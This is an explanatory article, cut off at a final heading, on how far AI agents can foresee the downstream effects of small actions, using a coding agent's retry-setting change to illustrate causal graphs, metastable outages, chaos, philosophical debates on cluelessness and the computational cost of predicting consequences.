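# How far AI agents can trace the consequences of their own small actions

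## What it means to trace an action's consequences

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders, usually with a language model choosing each step. Each action has effects that cause further effects, and this chain continues well past the point where the agent can predict it. Machine learning, decision theory and ethics all bear on how far an agent can predict and what it should do about the consequences it can't foresee. Small actions make these questions hard because an agent may take thousands of them with nobody checking, and each one looks too minor to think about.

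### A change to one default

Suppose a coding agent is asked to make a company's website more reliable. The site uses three services: the first calls the second, the second calls the third, and the third calls a database. Until now, a service whose call failed has passed the error back. The agent edits a shared default so that each service retries a failed call up to three times, for a maximum of four attempts in all. The edit changes one digit in a configuration file, and the tests pass.

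If the database fails, the third service tries it four times and then returns an error. The second service treats that error as a failed call and retries, calling the third service up to four times in total, which makes up to 16 attempts at the database. The first service does the same with the second, so one click by one user can cause up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts.

The arithmetic comes from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide for engineers on how outages spread, which describes three layers of retries above an overloaded database. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* has a taller version, in which five layers with three tries each multiply the database's load by 243. (Amazon counts three tries per layer, not three retries. With the agent's four attempts, five layers would give 1,024.)

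On an ordinary day almost none of this happens. Taken together, the three layers amount to trying the database until one attempt succeeds or 64 have failed. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of attempts per request is (1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p):

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average attempts per request |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
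| 90% | 10.0 |
| 99% | 47.4 |
| 100% | 64 |

With a healthy database, the edit adds one attempt per thousand requests, too few to notice on a dashboard. The lower rows, if anything, underestimate the added attempts, because the formula holds p fixed, while in an overload the extra attempts raise p.

The edit also works as intended, and a competent engineer might have made it. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates that a single retry raises a service's availability, as its clients experience it, from 99% to 99.99%, with some added delay. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), a paper by engineers at a large cloud company, credits resilience mechanisms of this kind with preventing or softening the vast majority of failures.

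### Seeing, setting and comparing

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to whatever it changes directly. For the retry edit, the arrows run from the default to the number of attempts per failed call, then to the number of requests arriving at the database, then to the database's response time, then to the number of failed calls, and then back to the number of requests, which creates a loop. The usual way to remove the loop is to give every node a time, so that failures in this second cause extra requests in the next. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), a study of planners that simulate their actions before taking them, builds its graphs this way.

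An action enters the graph as an intervention, which sets a node from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(x). P(y | x) is the chance of y among the cases where x happens to hold, and P(y | do(x)) is the chance of y when someone makes x hold. The two can differ a good deal. For example, retries and outages will appear together in the company's logs even if retries are harmless, because outages cause failed calls and failed calls cause retries. Google warns of the opposite mistake, in which engineers treat a spike in retries during an outage as a symptom when it is also making the outage worse. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases, so an agent about to set the default needs to know P(y | do(x)).

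Madapathi points out, however, that the two probabilities are equal if the agent observes the full state of the system and nothing hidden influences both its action and the outcome. A model will then learn the right answer from enough varied logs, without any causal inference methods. But a coding agent working inside a company's systems will rarely see their full state.

A consequence of an act is a difference between what happens after the act and what would have happened without it. The expected effect of an edit on some quantity Y is E[Y | do(edit)] − E[Y | do(no edit)], where both averages are over futures that start from the same state of the world.

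An example in Google's guide illustrates this comparison. A server can handle 10,000 requests per second, but 10,100 new ones arrive each second. Without retries, the server rejects 100 requests per second and the overload stays constant. If rejected requests are retried a second later, those 100 are added to the regular traffic, so 10,200 arrive and the server rejects 200. After five seconds, under Google's simplifying assumptions, 10,600 requests arrive per second with retries and 10,100 without. Until the server starts to fail, though, it answers 10,000 requests per second in either case, so comparing only the number of successful answers would show no consequence of retrying.

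The result also depends on which alternative the agent's edit is compared with. Compared with no retries, the edit raises the worst case from 1 attempt to 64. Amazon recommends retrying at a single point in the stack. Compared with that option, the edit raises the worst case from 4 attempts to 64 and adds almost no benefit, as the figures below will show.

After the fact, a harder question is whether the site would still have gone down on Tuesday if the default had stayed at zero. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in one particular case under a different action. Madapathi computes counterfactuals in three steps: recover from the record the chance events that occurred, change the action, and rerun the same chance events. For Tuesday, that means keeping the same surge of visitors and the same slow disk but setting the default back to zero.

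### What the agent's model contains

Only one of the two futures will ever happen, and neither has happened when the agent chooses, so the agent has to compare them using a world model, meaning whatever it uses to predict what follows from an action. This model may be an explicit simulator or may only be implicit in how the agent behaves. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers have used the term for everything from physics-like simulators to video generators, and that even a policy (a rule that picks actions from the information available) may capture something of how the world works without making an explicit forecast. For example, an agent that writes "retries = 3" without predicting the result still acts as though some things will follow and others will not.

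A rollout is one simulated run of the future, made step by step with a world model. Madapathi's planner uses rollouts in the standard way. It simulates each candidate action, followed by a few steps in which the agent does nothing, and rejects the action if any step breaks a safety condition. It then picks the remaining action that best serves the goal, or takes no action if none remain.

Such a rollout can fall short in two ways. The first is by not going deep enough, where depth is the number of links it follows down a causal chain. One link down from the retry edit, services repeat their failed calls. Two links down, more users get an answer, and an agent that stops there will approve the edit. The harm comes further down, when repeated calls pile up on a database that is already slow. An agent has to stop somewhere, if only because computing time is limited, and in this case its decision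 on the edit depends on where it stops.

Breadth is the number of different things in the world that the model represents. If the coding agent's model covers the repository and its tests but has no variable for the load on the database, running the model for longer will never predict an overload. Zhu rightly says that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and that different models may work at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for the decision. But the useful details can be in somebody else's service. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server of this kind and argue that giving original requests priority over retries in its queue can eliminate the failure. Whether the agent's edit is dangerous may therefore depend on a queueing rule in a file that the agent never opened.

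Shallow tests can hide both defects. Madapathi's paper withdraws a claim from its earlier version that a causal model cut safety violations 36-fold relative to a Transformer baseline. On re-running the experiments, Madapathi found that the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run, with no causal links between variables. It had scored well because every candidate action in the test directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so there was no causal chain to trace.

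### Four meanings of "negligible"

Someone who calls the retry edit's effect on the database negligible could mean any of these:

- The effect is physically small.
- The effect is not in the agent's world model.
- Nobody has observed the effect.
- The expected value of the effect is close to zero.

People easily confuse these four descriptions, but only the last bears directly on whether to make the edit. In that last sense, an effect is negligible when its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, is too small to change which action is best. The retry edit can fit any of the other three descriptions and still have an effect that isn't negligible in this sense.

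The edit is physically small, changing only one digit. It adds a tenth of a percent to the load when the database is healthy, but multiplies the load by up to 64 when the database is unhealthy. Measuring an effect only where it begins, or only under current conditions, therefore shows little about how large it could be elsewhere or under other conditions.

An effect's absence from the agent's model is an even weaker reason to dismiss it, because a model with no variable for an effect in practice predicts that the effect is zero. Madapathi tested that prediction in seven synthetic systems of 10 or 20 variables with known consequences. A planner that assumed its actions would change nothing broke the safety condition in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the system. A planner that had the true equations but worked from noisy observations broke it in about 4% to 16%. These percentages do not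 carry over to coding agents, because the systems were small, artificial and built so that the danger lay downstream of the action, and no language model took part. Ignoring effects should still make coding agents less safe. Whether an agent does wrong by ignoring an effect it could not have foreseen is a separate, moral question.

The fact that nobody has observed the effect is poor evidence here, though in other cases it can be good evidence. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step under a normal load of 30, with a retry for any request still waiting after four steps. Left alone, the server runs normally. A brief surge in demand disrupts it for a while, and then it recovers. After a longer surge, the backlog keeps growing even when demand returns to 30, because the server uses its capacity on repeats of requests it has already served. Engineers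 call this a metastable failure, meaning bad behaviour that continues after its trigger has ended. Someone who watched only the undisturbed run would not learn what happens after a long surge.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) distinguish a stable state, in which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone, from a vulnerable one, in which a bad enough trigger can cause a failure that persists after the trigger has gone. They prove that a system is stable whenever its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can amplify the overload. With no retries or other feedback, that factor is 1, and any load below capacity is safe. After the agent's edit, the factor can reach 64, so recovery is guaranteed only for loads below about 1.6% of capacity. The bound is conservative, and many systems run above it for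 years. Still, the edit immediately removed the database's guarantee of recovery while barely changing its load.

Waiting to see whether the edit causes problems does not help much. Suppose the edit leads to a retry storm once every two years on average. A given month will then pass without one about 96% of the time, compared with 100% if the edit were harmless, so a month without a retry storm is only weak evidence that the edit is harmless. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) describes systematic protection against unknown failures of this type as an open problem.

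Calculating an action's expected value requires the probabilities and stakes of its outcomes. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. Huang and colleagues collected 22 such failures at 11 organisations by reviewing hundreds of public incident reports and adding one case from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they studied, and outages most often lasted between four and ten hours.

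Some invented but moderate numbers are enough for the rest. Let the site handle a million requests a day, of which 0.1% fail for passing reasons. Retries rescue nearly all of those, about 365,000 a year. A six-hour outage loses 250,000 requests, so an extra one-percentage-point chance of such an outage each year costs 2,500 requests a year on average. Against having no retries, the agent's edit is a clear improvement, and its expected effect is far from zero in the good direction. Against retrying at a single layer it looks different. Four attempts at one layer already rescue practically every request that fails for a passing reason, so the extra layers add almost no benefit, and if they bring the extra percentage point of risk, the 2,500 lost requests are nearly all that remains. (Not quite all. Amazon notes that retrying only at the top of the stack can waste work that lower layers have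 already done.)

The one percentage point is a guess, and an agent would have to guess too. But to choose between the two versions, the agent only needs to judge that the added risk outweighs a little wasted work, which doesn't require a precise figure.

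## How a small effect grows or fades along a causal chain

The retry edit could do so much harm because each of the three services quadrupled the number of attempts it passed on. In many causal chains, each link similarly multiplies the effect that reaches it. If every link halves the effect, about 0.1% of it remains after ten links (0.5¹⁰). If every link multiplies it by 1.5, it grows to about 58 times its original size (1.5¹⁰). Over a long chain, the size of the first change matters less than whether the multipliers are above or below 1.

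Real multipliers vary, which can make averages misleading. Suppose each link multiplies the effect by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance and independently of the other links. The average multiplier is 1, so after ten links the average effect is the same size as at the start. Yet the median effect is only 24% of its original size, and the effect shrinks in 83% of runs. The remaining 17% of runs account for 78% of the average. Someone who watched only a few of these chains would probably conclude that effects fade, even though the expected effect stays the same.

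### Buffers and thresholds

Some links are buffers, such as spare stock in a warehouse or free space in a queue, which absorb a change up to some limit and pass nothing on. Past that limit, a slightly larger change can have a much larger effect. For Google's server with a capacity of 10,000 requests per second, an increase from 9,000 to 9,001 makes no difference further down the chain. At 10,001, the server rejects one request in the first second, but because rejected requests are retried, it is rejecting 3,600 per second after an hour.

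Buffers can also hide an effect without reducing its average. Suppose an agent orders one spare part from a supplier that restocks in crates of 100. Usually the part comes from an open crate and the factory makes nothing extra, but one order in 100 empties the crate and leads the factory to make 100 more. If the agent doesn't know how full the crate is, its order adds one part to the factory's output on average, the same as without crates. In a queue that empties every night, by contrast, a delay of a few seconds at noon is gone by morning.

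An act that crosses a threshold may only change when something happens. *Does butterfly affect?*, a forum post by a researcher in complexity science, uses the example of supercooled water, which is below its freezing point but still liquid. One speck of dust can freeze the whole pot. In an ordinary room, though, another speck would have frozen it a moment later, so the first speck brings the freezing forward slightly and does little else. Whoever cooled the water had the larger effect. The same goes for a database with three layers of retries above it: if surges in traffic are common, the edit that made the system vulnerable matters more than the particular surge that brings it down. (The post extends the argument to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the First World War. That is much more doubtful, since it assumes that some other incident would soon have started the war.)

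### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small changes grow without having to cross a threshold. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a weather simulation with about a dozen variables and entered one of them as .506 instead of .506127 (Campbell, 2025, *National Geographic*). The rounding changed the number by one part in 4,000, and the second run produced a very different forecast.

*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) showed that small differences grow in any system that follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into repeating itself. Because such a system has a limited range of states, it must at some point come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then almost retrace its earlier course indefinitely, which would make it very nearly periodic. This contradicts the assumption that it never settles into repeating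 itself, so small differences must grow. The strict version of the result sets aside start-up behaviour that dies out with time. Lorenz then demonstrated the result with three equations, simplified from a model of convection in a layer of fluid. All of their solutions were unstable, and almost all of them never repeated.

This proves that differences grow, without showing how fast. While a difference is small, it usually grows exponentially on average, from ε at the start to ε·e^(λt) at time t. The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If Δ is the size at which the difference starts to matter, it gets there at time

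T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

The doubling time is (ln 2)/λ. With a doubling time of one day, a difference that starts at a thousandth of Δ takes about ten days to matter, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Making the starting difference a thousand times smaller adds about ten days, so a millionth of Δ takes about 20 days and a billionth takes about 30.

Forecasters use the formula for measurement errors, but it also applies to acts. ε is then the physical change the act makes, and T is the time at which the world with the act differs appreciably from the world without it. Making an act a thousand times smaller therefore delays its consequences by ten days but doesn't otherwise reduce them. Unlike a multiplier of 1.5 that continues forever, growth in a chaotic chain has a limit, because two weather patterns can't differ by more than the full range of weather. The growth slows as the difference approaches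 that range.

### Why ever smaller differences buy less and less time

The formula puts no upper limit on T, since a small enough ε gives any horizon. But a model Lorenz published in 1969, of a fluid with motions of many sizes, does have a limit. In that model, two states that start almost identical become as different as two states picked at random within a finite time, and making the initial difference smaller cannot extend that time.

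Small features of the weather change faster than large ones. Lorenz (1972) estimated in *Predictability* that errors in the coarse structure of the weather double in about three days. Errors in fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double within hours or less, and after a day or so they cause errors in the coarse structure too. Halving the errors in coarse observations would extend forecasts by about three days if nothing else interfered, but halving the fine-scale errors, which Lorenz called a formidable task, would extend them by hours at most.

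Some invented numbers show how the total time can stay finite. Suppose a difference in the largest weather systems takes four days to ruin a forecast. A difference in features half their size takes two days to spread to them, a difference in features a quarter their size takes one day to spread to the half-size features, and so on. However small the features where the difference starts, the total of 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never reaches eight days. Each halving in size adds less time than the one before, from two days for the first to less than six minutes for the tenth.

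It is less certain how well this describes the real atmosphere. Lorenz said that the spread of errors from fine to coarse structure was less firmly established than the rest. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to an earlier study, from 1966, that found a doubling time of five days for errors. They also cite later criticism that the 1969 model can't put a number on the limit because it leaves out important atmospheric processes, including dissipation. In newer simulations that include such processes, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim got skilful forecasts beyond 30 days from an AI weather model, but only by tuning the starting conditions with knowledge of the weather that followed.

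Lorenz left open whether a butterfly in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas. A butterfly disturbs a very small volume of air, and he mentioned an unconfirmed hypothesis that the disturbance spreads in turbulent air but not in calm air. He also thought it entirely possible that errors cannot cross the equator. A chain of effects may well run through a chaotic stretch and then stop where the system is stable.

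### Changing the outcome without changing the odds

Lorenz opened the same talk with two propositions. If one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, so can every other flap by every other butterfly, and so can human activity. And if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur over the years, and at most change the order of weather events.

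An act could determine whether a tornado happens and still leave the chance of tornadoes unchanged. One of the replies to *Does butterfly affect?* compares this to whether the sum of a long list of whole numbers is odd or even. Raising any one number by 1 always changes the answer. But if another number on the list is equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the rest, the total is odd with probability ½ whether or not anyone raises the first number.

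The post and the critic who offered this comparison can both be right, because they mostly address different questions. The post considers how much a butterfly changes the probabilities of possible futures, given all the background noise, and concludes that it hardly changes them. The critic held everything else fixed, removed the butterfly, and pointed out that the hurricane might then take a different path. But a choice between two acts depends on their expected effects, and therefore on the probabilities.

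The total variation distance is a standard measure of how much two acts differ in their odds. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring sign, between the probabilities that the two acts give each possible outcome. It runs from 0, when the odds are identical, to 1, when the acts have no possible outcome in common. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, calls the same quantity a probability shift. In his simplest example, a way of tossing a coin that gives 60% heads has a distance of 0.1 from a fair toss.

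In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Along such a chain the total variation distance between two acts can never grow. If both acts give some state at least a 30% probability, that shared 30% moves on by the same rules in both cases and ends up in the same places. Only the unshared part can still differ, and some of that may come to overlap as well. In symbols, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities of state i under the two acts, and let Kᵢⱼ be the chance of moving from state i to state j. Then the distance after one more link is

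½ Σⱼ |Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)Kᵢⱼ| ≤ ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

because the chances of moving from i to all the possible next states add up to 1.

In some cases the distance shrinks. Suppose an agent chooses whether a company's main database starts in London or Dublin, and each day there is a 10% chance that it moves to the other city.

| Days later | Chance of London if it started in London | Chance of London if it started in Dublin | Distance |
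| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 33.6% | 0.328 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 44.6% | 0.107 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 49.4% | 0.012 |

The distance shrinks each day to 0.8 times its previous value, where 0.8 is 1 minus twice the chance of a move. After 20 days, the agent's decision changes the probability by about one percentage point.

Shiller has a slower version with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone keeps tossing the same coin until it lands against its bias, and then changes to the other. The distance between starting with one coin and starting with the other shrinks by a factor of 0.96 per toss, to about 0.017 after 100 tosses. (Shiller says less than 0.01, which is correct for a comparison with a fair coin but not for a comparison between the two starting coins.)

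The table doesn't show whether the database would be in a different city today if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose that at one company, an engineer moves the database to the other city on one day in ten. If the engineer would have moved it on the same days regardless of the agent's choice, that choice still determines the city after 20 days, and even after 20 years. At a second company, the engineer tosses a fair coin to pick the city on one day in five. The chance of a move is again 10% a day, but the agent's choice no longer affects the city after the first toss, so the chance that it still makes a difference after 20 days is 1.2%. The odds of the database being in each city are the same at both companies on every day in the table, so an agent that cares only about where the database will be has no reason to find out which company it works for.

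The theorem applies only to complete descriptions of the world. On a coarser description, the distance can start near zero and rise. On the evening of the retry edit, the chance that the site is down is practically the same with or without the edit, but a year later the chance that it has had an outage may differ by a percentage point. The complete states differed all along, since only one of them contained the edited file. Any act that changes anything starts with a distance of 1 between complete states, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the act will hardly affect outages. The distance shrinks in the table because of the daily 10%. If nothing ever reverses a change, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the distance stays at 1.

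### When the stakes grow

The distance also limits the expected effect. If V is the value of an outcome and d is the distance between acts a and b, then

|E[V | do(a)] − E[V | do(b)]| ≤ d × (highest V − lowest V)

Suppose that having the database in London after 20 days is worth $1,000 and having it in Dublin is worth nothing. The agent's choice on day 0 then has an expected effect of about $12.

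But the second factor, the amount at stake, can change too. If it grows by 25% a day while the gap between the odds shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size, the two changes cancel out and the expected effect stays constant. If it grows by 30% a day, the expected effect more than doubles over the 20 days, even though the odds converge just as in the table. Distant effects can therefore be called negligible only if the odds are shown to converge faster than the stakes grow.

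Growth and fading can also offset each other without anyone arranging it. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, describes a Galton board, a vertical board with rows of pegs that knock falling balls left or right before they land in bins at the bottom. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but moving the release point to the left moves the whole heap of balls left. Suppose each peg sends a ball half a bin to either side with equal chance, and someone moves the release point by one bin. The total variation distance between the old and new odds is about 0.08 after 100 rows of pegs and about 0.008 after 10,000. The average landing place still differs by exactly one bin, however many rows there are, because the balls spread over a wider range as the total variation distance shrinks.

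Many ordinary quantities behave like this. A dollar added to a company's account is, on average, still there a year later, however much its income and spending fluctuate, as long as neither depends on the balance. This effect could never be detected from a single year's accounts. If something pulls the quantity back towards a usual level, as when a queue clears during the nightly lull, the average effect fades too.

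### Does an ordinary act change the distant future?

Philosophers disagree about whether the effects of everyday acts last. James Lenman argued in 2000 that many of them do, in a case against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. His main example, as Shiller retells it, is a bandit named Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) state the general claim behind the story, that acts affecting who will exist typically have massive and inscrutable consequences, and that a great many seemingly insignificant acts are among the causes of such acts.

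A trivial act can plausibly have large, lasting effects by changing which children are conceived. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which slightly changes the timing of many others whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the change in timing almost certainly alters which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things for a lifetime and may have different descendants.

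The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects spread out and eventually become negligible, which others have compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the act is likely to increase with each generation. She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n, from about 80 units for 10,000 effects to about 800 for a million. The histories with and without the act therefore tend to end up further apart in value as n grows, although the expected difference between them is zero for every n.

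Shiller accepts that acts change who is born but argues that they usually don't change the odds of anything people care about, such as whether Australia remains a democracy. He assumes that the world contains genuine chance, so each act leaves open an enormous set of possible futures. He claims that the futures an ordinary act leaves open are like a random sample of all the futures that were possible before it. Large random samples from the same population resemble each other, so two such acts leave open nearly the same mix of good and bad futures. Had Richard killed Angie, Hitler would not have been born, but someone much like him might have been about as likely to appear. Shiller compares the centuries in between to a shuffle. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the odds of drawing it if someone then shuffles the deck fairly.

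He supports the word "enormous" with rough arithmetic. On generous assumptions, the total value of humanity's future could take about 10³¹ distinguishable levels. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If each order led to a different future, there would be about 10³⁶ possible futures for every level of value. With samples that large, chance differences between two acts would be extremely small.

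The numbers only help if the sample is like a random one, and most of the dispute is about whether it is. A poll of party members, for example, doesn't become less biased when more members answer it. Shiller gives three reasons to expect no shared bias: an act works through coincidences with other events, later events can reverse its influence, and any lasting bias would have to survive in histories that have little else in common. These are good reasons when applied to the influence of one birth on dictatorships 2,000 years later. They are weaker for anything that accumulates like the account balance above, where later events add noise without removing the original change.

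Shiller grants that some acts clearly have effects that may continue indefinitely. He thinks routine acts don't, partly because we seldom see such effects in hindsight. But hindsight covers only one history, which can't reveal a small shift in the odds. A one-in-a-million change in the chance of an event that kills ten million people would be invisible, yet it would change the expected number of deaths by ten. The real shifts are far smaller than this if the random-sample premise holds, but they may not be if it holds only roughly.

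Hájek objects to an earlier step, where Lenman's example compares what happened with what would have happened had Richard acted otherwise. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about what would have happened. If you had gone to the pub tonight and someone there had tossed a coin, it is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. Hájek thinks the same applies to conception and to the many chance events that follow it.

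Greaves avoids chance by assuming determinism, so that any sufficiently precise act leads to exactly one future. Hájek answers that "going to the pub" is far too imprecise. Arriving 17 milliseconds after a given second could lead to different children being born, and so to a different history, than arriving 18 milliseconds after it. Even a perfect description of your movements would leave out the rest of the world, which also shapes what happens next. Some philosophers hold that there are basic facts about what would have happened in every such case. Hájek takes their view seriously but can't see what would make those facts true.

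Hájek's doubt doesn't apply to counterfactuals inside a simulator such as Madapathi's, whose equations determine how each chance event would turn out under either action. For the real world, his view implies that there may be no right answer to whether the site would still have gone down on Tuesday, at least when the outcome depended on chance.

He adds a practical problem that he calls clumsiness. Even if God told you that the 17-millisecond arrival leads to a wonderful future and the 18-millisecond one to a terrible future, you couldn't time your steps precisely enough to use this. A coding agent is less clumsy in one respect, because it can choose every character of its edit, but it still can't control the millisecond at which each request reaches a busy server.

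Hájek's solution is to compare the chances of different outcomes instead of asking what would have happened. Small changes affect chances much less than they affect outcomes. The result of a coin toss may depend on tiny details of the throw, but the chance of heads is ½ no matter who throws it or how high. Likewise, he argues, arriving at the pub a millisecond later makes almost no difference to the chance that a future Hitler or a future Buddha is born. A large difference between acts can still shift the odds in a known direction, as moving the release point does on the Galton board. He is almost certain that giving to Oxfam has better expected consequences than a killing spree, even though he has no idea how history would unfold after either. He admits that it is harder to show that chances are this stable for human lives than for coins.

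## What it costs to compute distant consequences

Hájek argues that acts differ in the chances they give to each outcome, but an agent would still have to compute those chances. The most direct method is to list every way things could go. If the world can react in ten ways at each step, there are ten possible futures after one step, 100 after two and 100 million after eight. With b reactions per step and d steps, there are b^d futures, so doubling the number of steps squares the number of futures. A computer that checks a million futures per second needs 100 seconds for eight steps and about 317 years for 16. If the agent can also choose among five actions at each step, even eight steps take more than a year.

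*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes how classical game-playing programs limit the depth of their search and prune unpromising branches. Pruning is less safe for tracing side effects. If an agent keeps only the three most likely reactions at each step, it has 6,561 futures after eight steps. If those three reactions have a combined probability of 90% at each step, the futures it keeps cover only 43% of the probability after eight steps and 19% after 16. Rare failures such as a retry storm will mostly be among the futures the agent discarded.

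Merging futures that reach the same state reduces the computation further. The database that moves between London and Dublin has over a million possible histories after 20 days, but on any day it is in one of two cities. Working out the two probabilities day by day takes four multiplications a day, or 80 in all. With this method, the computation grows in proportion to the number of days, but it grows exponentially with the number of variables, because a model with 30 yes/no variables has about a billion possible states.

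### What a causal graph saves

A causal graph avoids storing all those states. For each variable it needs only a table of probabilities given that variable's direct causes. With 30 yes/no variables and at most three direct causes each, at most 240 numbers describe the whole system. (Computer scientists call such a graph with its tables a belief network or Bayesian network.)

A small description doesn't guarantee a quick answer, though. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. The proof encodes one of these problems as a network. For example, a network could contain 100 coin tosses, a long list of conditions that each involve three of the coins, and a final variable that is true only if every condition holds. The probability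 that this variable is true is above zero exactly when some combination of heads and tails satisfies the whole list, so a method that always computed the probability quickly would also quickly determine whether such a combination exists. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves a similar result for finding the single most probable state of a network, even when the network's description is no longer than its list of variables.

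CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists a 1993 result by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Their result concerns methods that guarantee their accuracy on every network. But an agent that knows the present state and only simulates forwards can estimate a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, from about 18,400 rollouts, no matter how many variables there are.

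Two tasks remain hard. The first is distinguishing a tiny probability from zero. In the coin puzzle, for example, sampling would almost certainly miss a single solution among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The second is inferring hidden causes from observations, such as working out from error logs which disk is slow. An agent could simulate many possible pasts and keep those that reproduce the logs, but if the logs had a one-in-a-million chance of looking as they do, it would keep only about one simulation in a million. A coding agent that can't see the full state of the company's systems has to infer the hidden parts before it can predict what its actions will do.

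The proofs are about the worst case, and many networks are much easier. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that for certain classes of network some exact methods take less than exponential time. The best known are singly connected networks, which have at most one path between any two variables if the direction of the arrows is ignored. A plain chain is one example and a family tree without intermarriage is close to another. An algorithm by Pearl passes information along each arrow and finishes in time proportional to the size of the tables. (CNRS also lists a 2005 result that inference is NP-hard even in singly connected networks. The two are compatible, because the tables themselves can be enormous. A variable with 30 yes/no causes needs a table with a billion rows.)

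Loops appear when one cause affects several parts of the system. The retry default affects all three services, which also affect one another, so there are several paths between them. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, analyse a method that fixes the values of a few well-chosen variables to remove the loops, solves the simpler network for each combination of values, and combines the answers. The agent's own action already fixes the retry default, but the services may also share a network, a time of day and a set of customers. Twenty yes/no variables of this kind require about a million passes, and Suermondt and Cooper prove that finding the best set of variables to fix is itself NP-hard. Their quick method finds a small set, though not always the smallest. In practice, an agent can therefore compute exact answers about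 a long chain with few shared causes, but often can't do so for a short chain in a system with many.

### Sampling a small difference

Rollouts avoid both enumeration and exact inference. The computation they need grows in proportion to the number of steps, and their accuracy doesn't depend on how many futures are possible. But the expected effect of an act is the difference between two predictions, and the random error in each prediction can easily be larger than that difference.

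A standard calculation gives the number of rollouts needed. Suppose the act changes the probability p of some bad outcome by a small amount δ. The outcome either occurs or doesn't in each rollout, so each result has variance p(1 − p). With n separate rollouts for each option, the estimated difference has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n and a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n).

A test at the 5% significance level reports a difference when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

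δ = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), and therefore n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

When p is near 0.5 this becomes n ≈ 3.92/δ². An effect ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rollouts:

| Change in probability | Rollouts per option |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 390 |
| 0.01 | 39,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.9 million |
| 0.0001 | 390 million |
| 0.000001 | 3.9 trillion |

An agent that only has to choose between options doesn't need a scientist's standard of proof. If it picks the option that does better in its rollouts, about 354,000 rollouts per option give it an 80% chance of picking correctly when the effect, δ, is 0.001. That is an eleventh of the number in the table, but the number of rollouts needed still grows as 1/δ².

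When an outcome is rare under both options, p(1 − p) is small, so fewer simulated runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size. In the retry example, the extra layers of retries raised the yearly chance of a long outage by one percentage point, which was a guess. If they raise it from 1% to 2%, detecting the change would take about 2,300 simulated years per option, which is feasible with a fast simulator. If they raise it from one in a million to two in a million, detecting the change would take about 24 million simulated years per option.

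Depth also makes sampling more expensive when effects fade. The choice between London and Dublin changes the odds by 0.0115 after 20 days, which takes about 30,000 rollouts per option to detect. After 40 days it takes about 220 million. Each extra day multiplies the number by 1/0.8², or about 1.56, so the exponential cost that sampling seemed to avoid has come back. (The day-by-day calculation still gives the exact answer after 160 multiplications.)

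### Using the same chance events twice

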